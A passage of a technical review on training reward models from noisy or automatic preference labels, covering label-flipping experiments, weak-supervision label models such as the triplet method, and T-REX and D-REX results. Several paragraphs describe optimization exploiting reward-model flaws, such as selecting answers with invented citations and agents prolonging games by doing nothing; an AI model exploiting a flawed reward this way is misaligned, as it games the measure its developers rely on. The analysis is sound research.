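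The 65 percent labeler is a poor choice when data are scarce, because 1,000 of its labels provide only about as much information as 90 error-free ones. Data are rarely scarce with automatic orderings, since labeling requires no work beyond producing the outputs. Systematic errors are usually a bigger problem for these orderings than a high rate of random error.

The damage also depends on what the reward model can detect. If it could not detect invented citations, the same wrong labels would act much like random errors at a rate of 15 percent, and the model would not learn to reward invented citations. A more capable reward model is therefore more exposed to systematic errors.

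### Experiments that flip labels

Language model experiments mostly confirm that reward models can tolerate considerable random error. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly reversed between 0 and 50 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF, a set of human-labeled chatbot dialogues from Anthropic, and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the results. Reversing 10 percent of the labels lowered pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs ranked correctly, by only 0.9 percentage points. The smaller model's accuracy stayed above 61 percent with up to 30 percent of labels reversed. The average score difference between chosen and rejected answers was more sensitive, halving when 16 percent of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33 percent for the larger.

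Wu treats the stable accuracy as a blind spot in the metric. But at moderate error rates, at least, accuracy may be stable because the model still ranks responses correctly. The algebra of random errors predicts that the order of the rewards will survive while the differences between them shrink. For close pairs, the differences should halve at an error rate of 25 percent, which lies between Wu's two results.

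However, a reward model trained on labels with no information can still be biased toward longer answers. With half the labels reversed, scores had a correlation of 0.39 with answer length, up from 0.16 with the original labels.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports similar resilience for reward models trained on graded labels, which record how strongly one answer is preferred. Accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench was 80 percent with 25 percent of the labels replaced by random ones, 76 percent with half replaced, and 53 percent, close to chance, with all replaced. Random replacement is milder than reversal because some of the new labels are right by chance. With only two possible labels, half of them would be, so replacing 50 percent of the labels would create only 25 percent errors.

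The labels in such tests also contain errors before any are flipped. *RLTHF* (2025) describes an experiment that reversed the labels that conflicted with a trained model's predictions, which were 25 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20 percent in a dataset of summaries. DPO worked better on the altered labels than on the originals. Existing errors compound with the ones an experimenter adds. If 20 percent of labels are wrong at random and the experimenter reverses a random 20 percent, the total error rate is 32 percent, and the amount of data needed rises from 2.8 to 7.7 times what clean labels would require.

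Tolerance for label errors also depends on the type of reward model. Sun and colleagues compared Bradley-Terry models with plain classifiers, which look at one answer at a time and predict whether it won its comparison. They trained both on 40,000 pairs with simulated labelers whose error rates ranged from 5 to 38 percent, and evaluated them by best-of-500 sampling. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10 percent of the labels were wrong, and the classifiers did better at higher error rates.

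Sun and colleagues also found that comparing answers to different prompts produced better reward models than comparing answers to the same prompt. Mixing prompts widens the quality gap between answers, and their simulated labelers made fewer mistakes when the gap was wide. The advice to mix prompts does not apply to chronological labels, which are more accurate when both answers share a prompt.

### Tests with errors that are not random

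Most label-flipping tests flip labels uniformly at random. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), for example, compares training methods on three datasets at flip rates of 0, 20 and 40 percent. But *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that errors in real preference data typically depend on the pair, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts.

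In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) tested a 2.8-billion-parameter model on preference data with labels reversed either at random or based on answer length. The length-based reversals made the data favor shorter answers. Once they reached 20 percent, Dr. DPO, a variant of DPO built to withstand noisy labels, performed worse than ordinary DPO. A developer who assumes that chronological errors are random could therefore do worse with a noise-resistant method than without one.

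Cho and colleagues' method, GAPO, held up better in this test, but it offers less protection than its ranking suggests. It makes a small change to the model's parameters that is bad for the current batch of pairs as a whole, then gives less weight to the pairs whose score difference drops most. On a 7-billion-parameter model, reversing 20 percent of labels at random cut GAPO's win rate on the chatbot benchmark AlpacaEval 2 from 35.7 to 27.8 percent. SimPO, another DPO variant, which has no special defense against noise, fell from 32.1 to 25.1 percent. GAPO lost about as much as SimPO and stayed ahead because its win rate was higher before the labels were reversed.

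Errors caused by luck fall mostly on close pairs. Wu reversed the labels on either the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest score differences or the 30 percent with the largest. Reversing the closest pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models, while reversing the clearest ones left it largely intact. But Wu reversed every one of the close pairs, whereas a chronological label is still right slightly more than half the time on such pairs if the policy has improved and only luck causes errors.

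Menon and colleagues tested that case by training classifiers to tell handwritten sixes from sevens. They reversed labels more often for digits near the boundary between the two, but never with a probability above one half. With 30 percent of all labels reversed, a simple linear classifier was right on 94 percent of correctly labeled test digits, and with 45 percent reversed, on 69 percent. Digits are far easier to classify than chatbot answers, but the contrast with Wu's result fits the theory.

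Human labels also seem to be least reliable on close pairs. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from HH-RLHF 12 times each, and sorted the pairs by the difference between their reward model scores. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 83 percent of the fifth with the widest differences, but on less than half of the closest fifth. Some of this pattern arises because the reward model had trained on the same labels, and a wrong label tends to pull the two scores together. Still, Lin and colleagues got better reward models by dropping close pairs, even though this left less data. In the ten-checkpoint example with random errors, the benefit of dropping close checkpoints roughly equalled the loss from having less data, so dropping them may help more in practice than the formula suggests.

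### Accuracy on pairs and performance under optimization

Developers commonly judge a reward model by its pairwise accuracy. This is a reasonable guide if the model's mistakes are random. Suppose that true quality varies normally across answers and that each score equals the quality plus an independent, normally distributed error. If ρ is the correlation between scores and quality, then

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π.

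An accuracy of 85 percent implies a correlation of 0.89, so best-of-N sampling delivers 89 percent of the improvement that perfect scores would, for any N. The reward model that favors invented citations is also 85 percent accurate, but with 64 candidates it almost always picks a response that contains an invented citation. High pairwise accuracy is therefore not enough for a reward model that a developer will optimize against.

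The two models diverge because optimization changes which comparisons matter. The preference for invented citations affects 15 percent of comparisons between random pairs, but it nearly always decides the outcome among the highest-scoring of 64 candidates. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* describes the same process in reinforcement learning, where the policy amplifies the reward model's errors instead of suppressing them.

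Wu also tested this stage by generating 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and selecting among them with the reward models trained on altered labels. The reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selections. The improvement shrank as Wu reversed more labels, and it vanished at 50 percent. Yet every reward model's own scores rose with the number of candidates, including those of the model trained on pure noise. Because the model that scored the selections was trained on the same human labels, the test could not detect errors already in those labels.

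With DPO, accuracy on pairs can become a misleading guide to the quality of a model's answers. Chen and colleagues measured this accuracy as how often a language model gives the preferred answer in a pair a higher probability than the rejected one. Early in training, accuracy rose and fell with the model's win rate, the share of comparisons in which its answers beat another model's. Once the model had moved far from the reference model, accuracy and win rate moved in opposite directions.

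Errors in the test labels make the measure even less sensitive. If 25 percent of them are wrong at random, a perfect reward model scores only 75 percent, and a real loss of 10 percentage points in accuracy shows up as a loss of 5.

Sorting the mistakes by content is more informative than the overall figure. In the invented-citation example, about 15 of 100 random pairs contain exactly one answer with an invented citation, and the reward model gets all of them wrong. Anyone who checked the citations would notice the pattern at once, but to other readers the mistakes would look scattered.

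## Estimating labeler accuracy without human labels, and the effect of shared errors

Correcting a loss for label errors requires knowing the error rate, and a developer who has replaced human labels with an automatic ordering has no obvious way to measure it. If several labelers vote on the same pairs and make errors independently, the developer can estimate each one's accuracy from how often they agree. But automatic orderings often share errors, which can cause this method to greatly overestimate their accuracy.

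### Accuracy from agreement

Suppose a developer has recordings of a simulated walking robot from many training checkpoints, with varying amounts of injected noise. Each recording ends when the robot falls. Three labelers vote on which recording in each pair is better. The chronological labeler picks the one from the later checkpoint, the noise-level labeler picks the less noisy one, and the length labeler picks the longer one. They are right on 80, 70 and 65 percent of pairs, but the developer sees only their votes.

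Dawid and Skene addressed this problem for human observers in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm can start by using a majority vote to guess the right answers. It then measures each labeler against these guesses, revises the guesses by giving more weight to the labelers that seem accurate, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. With unlimited pairs from the robot example, the first round estimates the accuracies at 82.5, 79.5 and 76.5 percent. These are too high because each labeler's own vote counts toward the majority it is measured against. The second round gives 79, 75 and 71 percent, and later rounds approach the true accuracies.

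*Data Programming* applied the same idea to rules. It uses a few rules that each label a large part of the dataset, whereas crowdsourcing typically uses many workers who each label a few items. The method estimates each rule's accuracy and coverage by finding the values that make the observed votes most probable. Under certain conditions, the final model's error shrinks with the number of unlabeled items at the same rate as it would with labeled ones.

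Those conditions are hard to meet. The simplest version of the theorem assumes accuracies between 80 and 90 percent, which would exclude the noise-level and length labelers. It also assumes that, once the votes are known, the features available to the final model add no information about the right label. Systematic errors violate this assumption. If a labeler always prefers an answer with an invented citation, anyone who notices the citation knows the vote is wrong.

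The approach has still worked well in practice. In a user study of Snorkel, the system built on data programming, Ratner and colleagues found that subject experts built models 2.8 times faster than by hand labeling. Predictive performance was on average 45.5 percent higher than after seven hours of hand labeling. However, the experts wrote rules about the content of the data, so the result is weak evidence of how well rules that ignore content, such as automatic orderings, would work.

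### The triplet method

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, replaced the repeated guessing with a formula that uses three labelers at a time. Write each vote v as +1 if it prefers the recording listed first and −1 if it prefers the other, and write the right answer y in the same way. The product vy is +1 when the labeler is right and −1 when it is wrong. For a labeler with accuracy p, its average over many pairs is

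a = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

A labeler that guesses at random has an a of 0, and a perfect one has an a of 1.

The developer cannot compute vy without knowing y, but can multiply two labelers' votes together. Since y² = 1,

v₁v₂ = (v₁y)(v₂y).

If the two labelers make their errors independently, the average of this product equals the product of the averages. Calling the average M₁₂, and doing the same for the other two combinations, gives three equations:

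M₁₂ = a₁a₂, M₁₃ = a₁a₃, M₂₃ = a₂a₃.

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves a₁², so

a₁ = √(M₁₂M₁₃ / M₂₃).

The chronological, noise-level and length labelers (1, 2 and 3) have a values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, so the average products are 0.24 for labelers 1 and 2, 0.18 for 1 and 3, and 0.12 for 2 and 3. The developer would observe these as agreement on 62, 59 and 56 percent of pairs. The formula then gives a₁ = √(0.24 × 0.18 / 0.12) = 0.6, or an accuracy of 80 percent. The same calculation recovers 70 and 65 percent for the other two.

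With 1,000 independent pairs, the estimate of 80 percent has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, roughly the same as with 80 human-labeled pairs. Estimating accuracy takes far more data when a labeler is weak, because the formula then divides by a product close to zero. If the length labeler were right only 52 percent of the time, like the length rule that Hauptvogel and colleagues tested on chatbot dialogues, its average product with the noise-level labeler would be 0.016. Measuring that to within 10 percent would take nearly 400,000 pairs. Fu and colleagues proved an error bound that grows with the fifth power of 1/a for the weakest labeler, so halving that labeler's a makes the bound 32 times as large.

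With more than three labelers, each one belongs to several triplets, and Fu and colleagues take the mean or median of the resulting estimates. Using one random triplet per labeler instead lowered performance by an average of 23.8 points. Replacing abstentions with random votes lowered it by 25.6 points. A chronological labeler should therefore abstain when two recordings come from the same checkpoint, rather than vote at random.

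### Signs and weights

The formula gives the size of a₁ but not its sign. Accuracies of 20, 30 and 35 percent would produce the same three products as 80, 70 and 65 percent, because labelers that are usually wrong also agree with each other. *Passage Ranking with Weak Supervision* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) points out that data programming's model has the same ambiguity because of symmetry.

If only the length labeler is worse than chance, at 35 percent accuracy, its products with the other two become −0.18 and −0.12. The developer can then tell that it tends to disagree with the other two, but not whether it is the one worse than chance or they are. Assuming that most labelers beat chance settles the question. Knowing whether any one labeler beats chance is also enough, since the signs of the products then determine the rest.

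All the labelers can fall below chance together when a training run makes the model worse. If training makes a chatbot's answers longer and worse, chronological and length labels will both favor the worse answer, and their agreement will look like evidence that both are right. A few human judgments are a much safer way to tell whether a labeler is above or below chance. If those judgments are reliable, comparing a labeler with eleven of them and taking the majority result would distinguish 80 percent accuracy from 20 percent about 99 percent of the time.

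The estimated accuracies also show how much each vote should count. If either recording is equally likely to be better before the votes come in, and errors are independent, each vote contributes

log( p / (1 − p) )

to the logarithm of the odds. This log-odds weight is 1.39 for the chronological labeler, 0.85 for the noise-level labeler and 0.62 for the length labeler. The last two add up to 1.47, so together they narrowly outvote the chronological labeler.

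Merging the three labelers gives an accuracy of only 80.7 percent, barely better than chronology alone. The main benefit is knowing which labels to trust. The merged label is right 94.5 percent of the time on the 38.5 percent of pairs where all three labelers agree, but only 52 percent of the time on pairs where the other two oppose the chronological one. A developer could drop those opposed pairs or give them less weight in training.

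Weighted votes don't always beat a simple majority by much. Fu and colleagues compared the two on tasks such as finding interviews in television footage. They used F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of a model's detections that are right with the share of real cases it finds. For interviews, models trained on weighted votes scored 91.9, and those trained on majority votes scored 58.0. For commercials, the scores were 92.3 and 91.8.

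Xu and colleagues combined four automatic methods for judging whether a passage answers a question. On insurance questions, the model trained on weighted votes ranked a correct passage first 28.8 percent of the time, compared with 23.3 percent with majority votes. On two other datasets, weighted and majority votes gave almost identical results. Two of the four methods score passages by the words they share with the question, so they probably make many of the same mistakes, but the weights were calculated as if the methods' mistakes were independent.

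### Merging full rankings

An automatic ordering usually ranks more than two outputs. *Universalizing Weak Supervision* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2021) extended label models to rankings by writing each ranking as a list of +1 and −1 votes, one for each pair of items. A ranking of four checkpoints becomes six votes. If two such rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent checkpoints, they agree on five votes and disagree on one, so the average product of their votes is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The developer can then estimate accuracies from triplets of rankings, much as before.

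Merging the votes one pair at a time can produce a contradiction. If three labelers rank three items as ABC, BCA and CAB, the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Shin and colleagues avoid this with a weighted version of the Kemeny rule, which picks the complete ranking that disagrees least in total with the labelers, counting disagreements with accurate labelers more heavily. A computer can check all 120 possible rankings of five items, but twelve checkpoints have about 479 million, so approximate methods are more practical.

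Shin and colleagues tested this on board games, using the rankings from a games website as the true order. Their labelers ranked games by simple counts, such as how many users owned a game, wanted it or had commented on it. A model trained on 5,000 sets of games with merged rankings had an average error of 0.1915, which is roughly the share of pairs in the wrong order. With true rankings, the error was 0.1921 for 250 training sets and 0.1829 for 500. One true ranking was therefore about as useful as 20 merged ones, so merged rankings are a good substitute if they cost almost nothing. The counts all reflect popularity, so they probably share errors too.

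In a similar test on films, Shin and colleagues found that adding poor labelers raised the error even when votes were weighted. Merging the scores from three film-rating sources gave an error of 0.227 with either weighted or equal votes. Adding three poor heuristics raised it to 0.244 with weighted votes and 0.250 with equal votes. A developer with one good ordering may do better using it alone than merging it with several weak ones.

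### Errors that labelers share

The triplet formula requires the noise-level labeler to be just as accurate on the pairs that chronology gets wrong as on the pairs it gets right. This may not hold, because a chronological label depends only on the checkpoints and a noise-level label only on the noise, so the developer's plan for collecting recordings determines how often the two agree before anyone looks at a recording.

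If the developer chose noise levels at random for each checkpoint, the two labelers would agree on half of the pairs, however accurate they were. Their average product would be zero, and the formula would estimate both accuracies at 50 percent. If noise always decreased over the run, as exploration noise often does in reinforcement learning, they would agree on every pair, and the formula would estimate both accuracies at 100 percent. The product of 0.24 in the robot example matched the true accuracies only because the collection plan happened to produce that value.

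Suppose instead that later recordings tend to have less noise, so that the two labelers agree on 69.5 percent of pairs, while all three accuracies stay the same. The average product of the chronological and noise-level votes rises from 0.24 to 0.39. Both labelers are now wrong on 9.75 percent of pairs, instead of 6 percent. If the length labeler's errors remain independent, the other two products don't change, and the estimates become:

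| Labeler | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 80% | 80% | 88.2% |
| Noise-level | 70% | 70% | 75.5% |
| Length | 65% | 65% | 61.8% |

Shared errors raise the estimated accuracy of the labelers that share them and lower that of the independent one. With these estimates, the chronological labeler has enough weight to outvote the other two together, so the merged label always follows chronology. That happens to be the best choice here, by a small margin, but the model's confidence is far too high. When the chronological and noise-level labelers agree and the length labeler disagrees, the model gives the merged label a 93 percent chance of being right, while the true figure is 77 percent.

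A developer can reduce this problem by using only one ordering based on where outputs came from and combining it with labelers that examine the outputs, such as a length rule and a judge model. But labelers that examine the outputs can also share a bias. A judge model that favors long answers will tend to make the same errors as a length rule.

In the worst case, all the labelers track the same feature instead of quality. For example, three labelers might pick the longer of two chatbot answers 80, 70 and 65 percent of the time, with independent errors in judging length and no other information about quality. The triplet method would estimate their accuracies as 80, 70 and 65 percent. If the longer answer is better only 52 percent of the time, their true accuracies are between 50.6 and 51.2 percent. The method has measured how well the labelers detect length, and more pairs would only make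 that measurement more precise.

Bach, He and colleagues (2017), in *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data*, saw a milder version of this when they added copies of a random labeler to a set of rules for finding chemicals that cause diseases. A label model that assumed independence became more confident in the random labeler as the number of copies grew. One of their collaborators had also created duplicates by accident, by writing each rule once for the words in a sentence and once for their dictionary forms. The two forms were often identical, and performance suffered considerably. Labeling pairs by checkpoint number, training step and amount of training data would produce three copies of one chronological labeler.

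Labelers can share errors even without a common bias, because some pairs are harder than others. Suppose three labelers are each 90 percent accurate on recordings from early in training, when the robot improves quickly, and 60 percent accurate on later ones, and that their errors are independent within each stage. If half of the pairs come from each stage, the average accuracy is 75 percent, but the triplet method estimates 79 percent from the pooled votes. Applied to each stage separately, it would recover the correct accuracies. Fu and colleagues developed a version that re-estimates accuracies from a moving window of recent data. In simulations, this version did better than a single estimate when conditions changed a lot and worse when they changed little.

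### Learning which labelers depend on each other

Three labelers are too few to detect a shared error from symmetric votes like these, because there are three observable products but four unknowns (the three accuracies and the strength of the dependence). A fourth labeler provides a check. Suppose it is 60 percent accurate and its errors are independent of the others' errors. Combining the chronological labeler with the length labeler and this new one gives the chronological labeler's correct accuracy of 80 percent. Both triplets that combine the chronological labeler with the noise-level labeler give 88 percent. The conflict shows that something is wrong, but the median of the three estimates is still 88 percent.

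Bach and colleagues automated the search for dependencies between labelers. Their method predicts each labeler's votes from the others' votes, averaging over the unknown right answer, and applies a penalty that removes weak dependencies. On three tasks of extracting facts from documents, modeling the dependencies it found raised F1 by an average of 1.5 points. The largest gain, 2.6 points, was on the task with 233 rules, many of which overlapped. Once the method identified the copies of the random labeler as dependent, they no longer outvoted the real rules.

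*Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models* (Varma, Sala and colleagues, 2019) analyzes all the labelers at once, starting with the inverse of the covariance matrix of their votes. This inverse shows how two labelers vary together after accounting for the others. The hidden right answer affects every entry, whereas direct dependencies between labelers affect only a few, and robust principal component analysis can separate the two patterns. On four tasks, this method raised F1 by 2.2 to 4.6 points compared with assuming the labelers were independent.

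Their condition for a unique answer requires at least 41 labelers, even if each depends on at most one other and all have equal accuracies and correlations. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. On a task with only three labelers, recognizing photographs that contain people, the method found one dependency and gained 4.4 points. A developer with three automatic orderings might see a similar gain, but the theory does not guarantee it.

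Modeling too many dependencies can be worse than ignoring them. In *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models*, Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (2021) wrote 135 rules that classified film reviews by words and phrases, and 85 that separated professors' biographies from teachers'. Many of the dependencies were obvious. For example, a rule for "not worth" should override a rule for "worth". They even used the true labels to select the best-supported dependencies. Modeling a few of them improved the results on film reviews very slightly, but modeling more than a handful lowered performance by up to 8 points on the 100-point ROC-AUC scale, which measures how often a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

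Rühling Cachay and colleagues suspect that the rules were close to independent, and note that a more complex model often needs more data. The dependencies they modeled were also more complicated than those behind the earlier gains, many of which came from rules that simply voted alike. But performance in their tests also fell when they used Bach and colleagues' method to find the dependencies, so complexity may not fully explain the drop.

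When there are only a few automatic orderings, the developer usually has better information about how they depend on each other than a structure-learning algorithm does, because the collection records show exactly how checkpoint, noise level and model size vary together. If two orderings almost always agree because of how the developer collected the outputs, dropping one is simpler and safer than estimating the dependence.

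### Calibration on a small human-labeled sample

Comparing a labeler with human labels measures its accuracy without any assumption about the other labelers. *Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems* (Vasudevan, 2025) describes a job-search system at LinkedIn that does this. An in-house team judged whether each of 4,500 search results was extremely irrelevant. The system used these judgments to set log-odds weights for ten rules, such as one that checks whether a job is at the right level of seniority. On held-out results, the merged rules achieved an ROC-AUC of 86. The developers could then relabel hundreds of millions of training examples.

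Vasudevan calculates that it takes about 1/E² human-labeled examples to estimate, to within E, how often a rule votes a certain way, or 400 examples for a margin of 5 percentage points. This is a worst case, and for a labeler with 80 percent accuracy, 400 examples give a margin of about 4 points.

The same sample can reveal shared errors. In the robot example, the chronological and noise-level labelers would both be wrong on about 39 of 400 pairs, compared with about 24 if their errors were independent. The excess would be clear in most samples of this size. The LinkedIn system still assumed independence when it combined the rules, although Vasudevan reports that small violations of this assumption did not significantly affect the final search model.

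People can also judge the labelers themselves. Boecking, Neiswanger and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Weak Supervision*, showed users candidate rules and asked whether each was likely to beat chance. In tests on text, users would have had to label at least three times as many individual documents to match the classifier produced from 200 such answers. For a chronological label, a person would judge whether the later checkpoints in a run are better on average, and may be able to do so after watching a few recordings from the start and end of the run.

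Boecking and colleagues also derived a score for ranking labelers, which is a (twice the accuracy minus one) multiplied by coverage. Hauptvogel and colleagues' length rule, which barely beats chance, scores 0.036, and their offensive-word rule, which rarely picks an answer, scores 0.003. A chronological labeler that is 80 percent accurate and never abstains scores 0.6. The ranking assumes that labelers are independent, so a duplicate of the chronological labeler would score as high as the original.

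### Pairs from the same training run

Pairs can share errors just as labelers can. Twelve checkpoints give 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, and each checkpoint appears in 11 of them. If the run collapses at the end and the last checkpoint is the worst, the chronological label is wrong on all 11 pairs that include it. That is 17 percent of the labels, slightly more than the 15 percent that T-REX tolerated in Brown and colleagues' tests. A bad checkpoint in the middle of the run makes fewer labels wrong. If the sixth checkpoint is the worst and the others are in order, only its five pairs with earlier checkpoints are mislabeled.

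Collecting more pairs from this run doesn't help. With 100 recordings from each checkpoint, the developer can form 660,000 pairs of recordings from different checkpoints. If the last checkpoint's recordings are all worse than the others, 110,000 of the labels are wrong, which is still 17 percent. Extra recordings average out the luck in individual games or answers, but every recording from the collapsed checkpoint gets the same wrong rank.

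Even random errors average out more slowly than the number of pairs suggests, because pairs share recordings. Suppose the policy isn't improving at all and each of the 12 checkpoints has one recording. Chronological labels are then right half the time on average. The share of correct labels would have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points if the 66 pairs were independent, but it is 11 points here because each recording appears in 11 pairs. The 66 pairs are therefore only as informative as about 20 independent ones. Similarly, the 1,035 pairs from 46 recordings are as informative as about 96 independent ones. The triplet method's standard error of 4 points at 1,000 pairs would therefore be much too small if all the pairs came from so few recordings.

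Some label models account for dependence between neighboring items. To find interviews in video, Fu and colleagues linked the unknown correct labels of six neighboring frames, since an interview usually continues from one frame to the next. Their model scored 91.9, whereas a data programming model that treated each frame separately scored 8.7. Such links help when neighboring items have similar correct labels, but they won't help detect that a whole run has deteriorated if all the labelers miss it.

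Adding runs helps more than measuring one run more precisely, provided the runs don't all fail in the same way. Suppose the accuracy of chronological labels varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points around an average of 80 percent. Even if one run's accuracy were measured perfectly, using it to estimate that average would give a standard error of 10 points. Taking 100 independent pairs from each of ten runs would reduce the standard error to about 3.4 points.

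Labelers that examine the outputs can help locate a misplaced checkpoint. In the robot example, the developer could compare chronological and length labels separately for each checkpoint. If the labels agree on most pairs but disagree on most of those that include the last checkpoint, either the policy has collapsed or length has stopped being a good sign of quality. The developer should be able to tell which by watching a few recordings.

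Because pairs from the same run are dependent, a developer should also test the reward model on pairs from separate runs. If the training and test pairs come from the same run, both contain the collapsed checkpoint with the same wrong labels, so the test would count a learned preference for falling over as correct. Humans should label at least some of the test pairs in case the separate runs collapsed too.

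## Simulated control experiments with rankings by training time and injected noise

Simulated robots and video games have a known score. Researchers can hide the score, train a reward model on an automatic ordering, train a new policy on that reward model, and then use the score to evaluate the policy. Brown and colleagues tested chronological labels this way with T-REX and then noise-level labels with D-REX.

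### Ranking recordings by training time

T-REX fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the summed scores of two clips. In a clip of 50 moments, an average advantage of 0.04 per moment adds up to 2, which gives a predicted preference of 88 percent. The label covers the whole clip, so the network has to infer which features of single moments separate better clips from worse ones.

The robots were the two-legged HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant. Each had to move forward as fast as possible without falling. Brown and colleagues trained each robot on its true reward with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They saved a checkpoint every 5 updates for 500 updates and made one 1,000-step recording from each checkpoint. They kept only the worst 9 to 40 of these 100 recordings, depending on the robot and the stage of the experiment, with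 later stages including better recordings. They then trained five networks to learn a reward from random pairs of clips, and used PPO to train a new policy on the networks' average score plus the simulator's usual penalty for effort.

The experiment ranked the same recordings in two ways, by true return and by time alone. The table gives the average distance the new policies traveled. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) imitates recordings without using rankings.

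| Robot and stage | Best recording | Ranked by true return | Ranked by time | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.52 | 46.90 | 51.39 | 7.39 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 44.98 | 61.56 | 54.90 | 8.42 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.87 | 143.40 | 154.67 | 26.28 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.70 | 15.13 | 10.66 | 8.09 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.40 | 10.10 | 11.41 | 10.99 |
| Hopper 3 | 7.95 | 15.80 | 11.17 | 12.63 |
| Ant 1 | 1.56 | 4.93 | 5.55 | 0.95 |
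| Ant 2 | 54.64 | 7.34 | 1.28 | 5.84 |

Ranking by time did better than ranking by true return in four of the eight cases and beat the best recording in seven. This is a good result for labels that need no human effort, but some of the differences are mostly noise. In HalfCheetah's third stage, ranking by time made the outcome much less predictable. The distances had a standard deviation of 57, compared with 4 for the true ranking, so a lead of 11 means little.

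Ranking by time hurt performance most clearly in Hopper's third stage. The policy trained on the true ranking traveled 15.80, almost as far as the 15.94 that PPO achieves with the true reward, while the policy trained on the time ranking traveled only 11.17. GAIL did better than the time-ranked policy, at 12.63, although Brown and colleagues write that the time-ranked policies beat GAIL everywhere except in Ant's second stage. In that Ant stage, even the policy trained on the true ranking traveled only 7.34, far short of the best recording's 54.64, so incorrect labels were not the main problem.

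Brown and colleagues also used the true returns to select the recordings, which a developer without a known reward could not do. This probably made the test harder for the ranking by time. A recording from late in training was among the worst only if the robot had done badly that time, perhaps by falling early, but the ranking still placed it near the top. Capping the returns also makes the improvement from early to late recordings smaller relative to random variation, so each label is less likely to be correct. Recordings from the first few checkpoints, which anyone could collect, would probably have had fewer labeling errors. Brown and colleagues did not report how many of the chronological labels were wrong.

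The stage also influenced how the new policy moved. During its original training, HalfCheetah crawled before it began to walk upright. With the true ranking, a reward learned from the earliest recordings produced a faster crawl, and one learned from third-stage recordings produced a nearly optimal gait. The policies trained with T-REX moved much faster than those in the recordings, but in a similar style.

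### How many wrong labels T-REX tolerated

The finding that T-REX tolerates up to about 15 percent wrong labels comes from Hopper's first stage. Nine recordings make 36 pairs, so 15 percent is about five pairs. Swapping neighbors in the ranking mostly mislabels pairs of similar quality, so the test gives little evidence about whether T-REX would still work if performance collapsed at the end of a run, which would rank one bad recording above all the others.

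The crowdworkers' labels for Atari games contained more natural errors. Between 54 and 59 of the 66 pairs for each game had a usable majority label. T-REX trained on these labels still beat the best recording in five of eight games.

Label accuracy was a poor predictor of how well T-REX would do in a game. In the shooting game Beam Rider, 63 percent of the labels were right, and T-REX scored 3,457, slightly more than the 3,336 it scored with the true ranking. In the racing game Enduro, 58.6 percent were right, and T-REX scored almost nothing, compared with 587 with the true ranking. The Enduro accuracy is below the range of 63 to 88 percent that Brown and colleagues give in their text. These percentages work out to 34 correct labels in each game, with 20 wrong ones in Beam Rider and 24 in Enduro.

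Four extra errors seem unlikely to explain the whole difference. It probably mattered which pairs were wrong, and Enduro was a difficult case because T-REX could not learn it from short clips even with perfect labels. In Hero, a maze game, T-REX failed both with 78 percent accurate labels and with the true ranking. None of the Atari experiments ranked games by training time, so this study's direct evidence for chronological labels comes from three robots that all had to move forward.

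### Ranking recordings by injected noise

D-REX needs only a few demonstrations, not a record of a training run. It uses behavioral cloning to train a policy that predicts the demonstrator's action in each situation, then adds noise to that policy. For the robots, Brown and colleagues used 20 noise levels from 0 to 95 percent, with five recordings at each. They discarded pairs whose noise levels were less than 30 percentage points apart, because this made reward learning more stable. That rule excludes 85 of the 190 possible pairs of levels and is similar to dropping pairs of close checkpoints.

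Their argument for why noise lowers performance counts mistakes. Suppose the cloned policy picks the best action with probability β, and there are so many actions that a random one is almost never the best. If the policy acts at random with probability ε, it picks the best action with probability β(1 − ε), so the expected number of mistakes in T steps is

T × [1 − β(1 − ε)].

With β at 0.6 and T at 1,000, this gives 550 mistakes at 25 percent noise and 700 at 50 percent. The standard deviation at each noise level is only about 15, so the noisier recording will almost certainly contain more mistakes.

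The calculation assumes that each state has one best action, that β is the same everywhere, and that the states a policy visits are independent of each other. It also doesn't show how much mistakes lower the return, since some have no effect and others end the game. Brown and colleagues add a bound on how far a noisy policy can fall behind an expert. The bound grows with the noise, but that doesn't prove that the return falls. Their measurements are better evidence, because returns declined almost steadily on average as they added noise.

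Even when every noise-level label is correct, a reward model can fit the labels by detecting the noise. Random actions make movement jerky, so a network that rewards smooth movement could rank the training recordings well without learning anything about the task.

D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks. The return on HalfCheetah rose from 188 to 973, and the score on Beam Rider rose from 2,216 to 7,220. The gain on Seaquest was much smaller, from 720 to 801. On Hopper, D-REX averaged 2,072 with a standard deviation of 1,574, and GAIL scored higher, at 2,700.

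Some of the improvement on Atari games came from staying alive longer. Brown and colleagues mapped each learned score to a value between 0 and 1 before training the policy, so every extra moment of play earned reward. They also trained agents with a constant reward of 1 per time step, and these agents beat the best demonstration on Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert. On Beam Rider they scored 5,584, so rewarding survival alone produced about two-thirds of D-REX's improvement. The constant reward failed completely on Enduro and Seaquest, because an agent can prolong those games forever by doing nothing.

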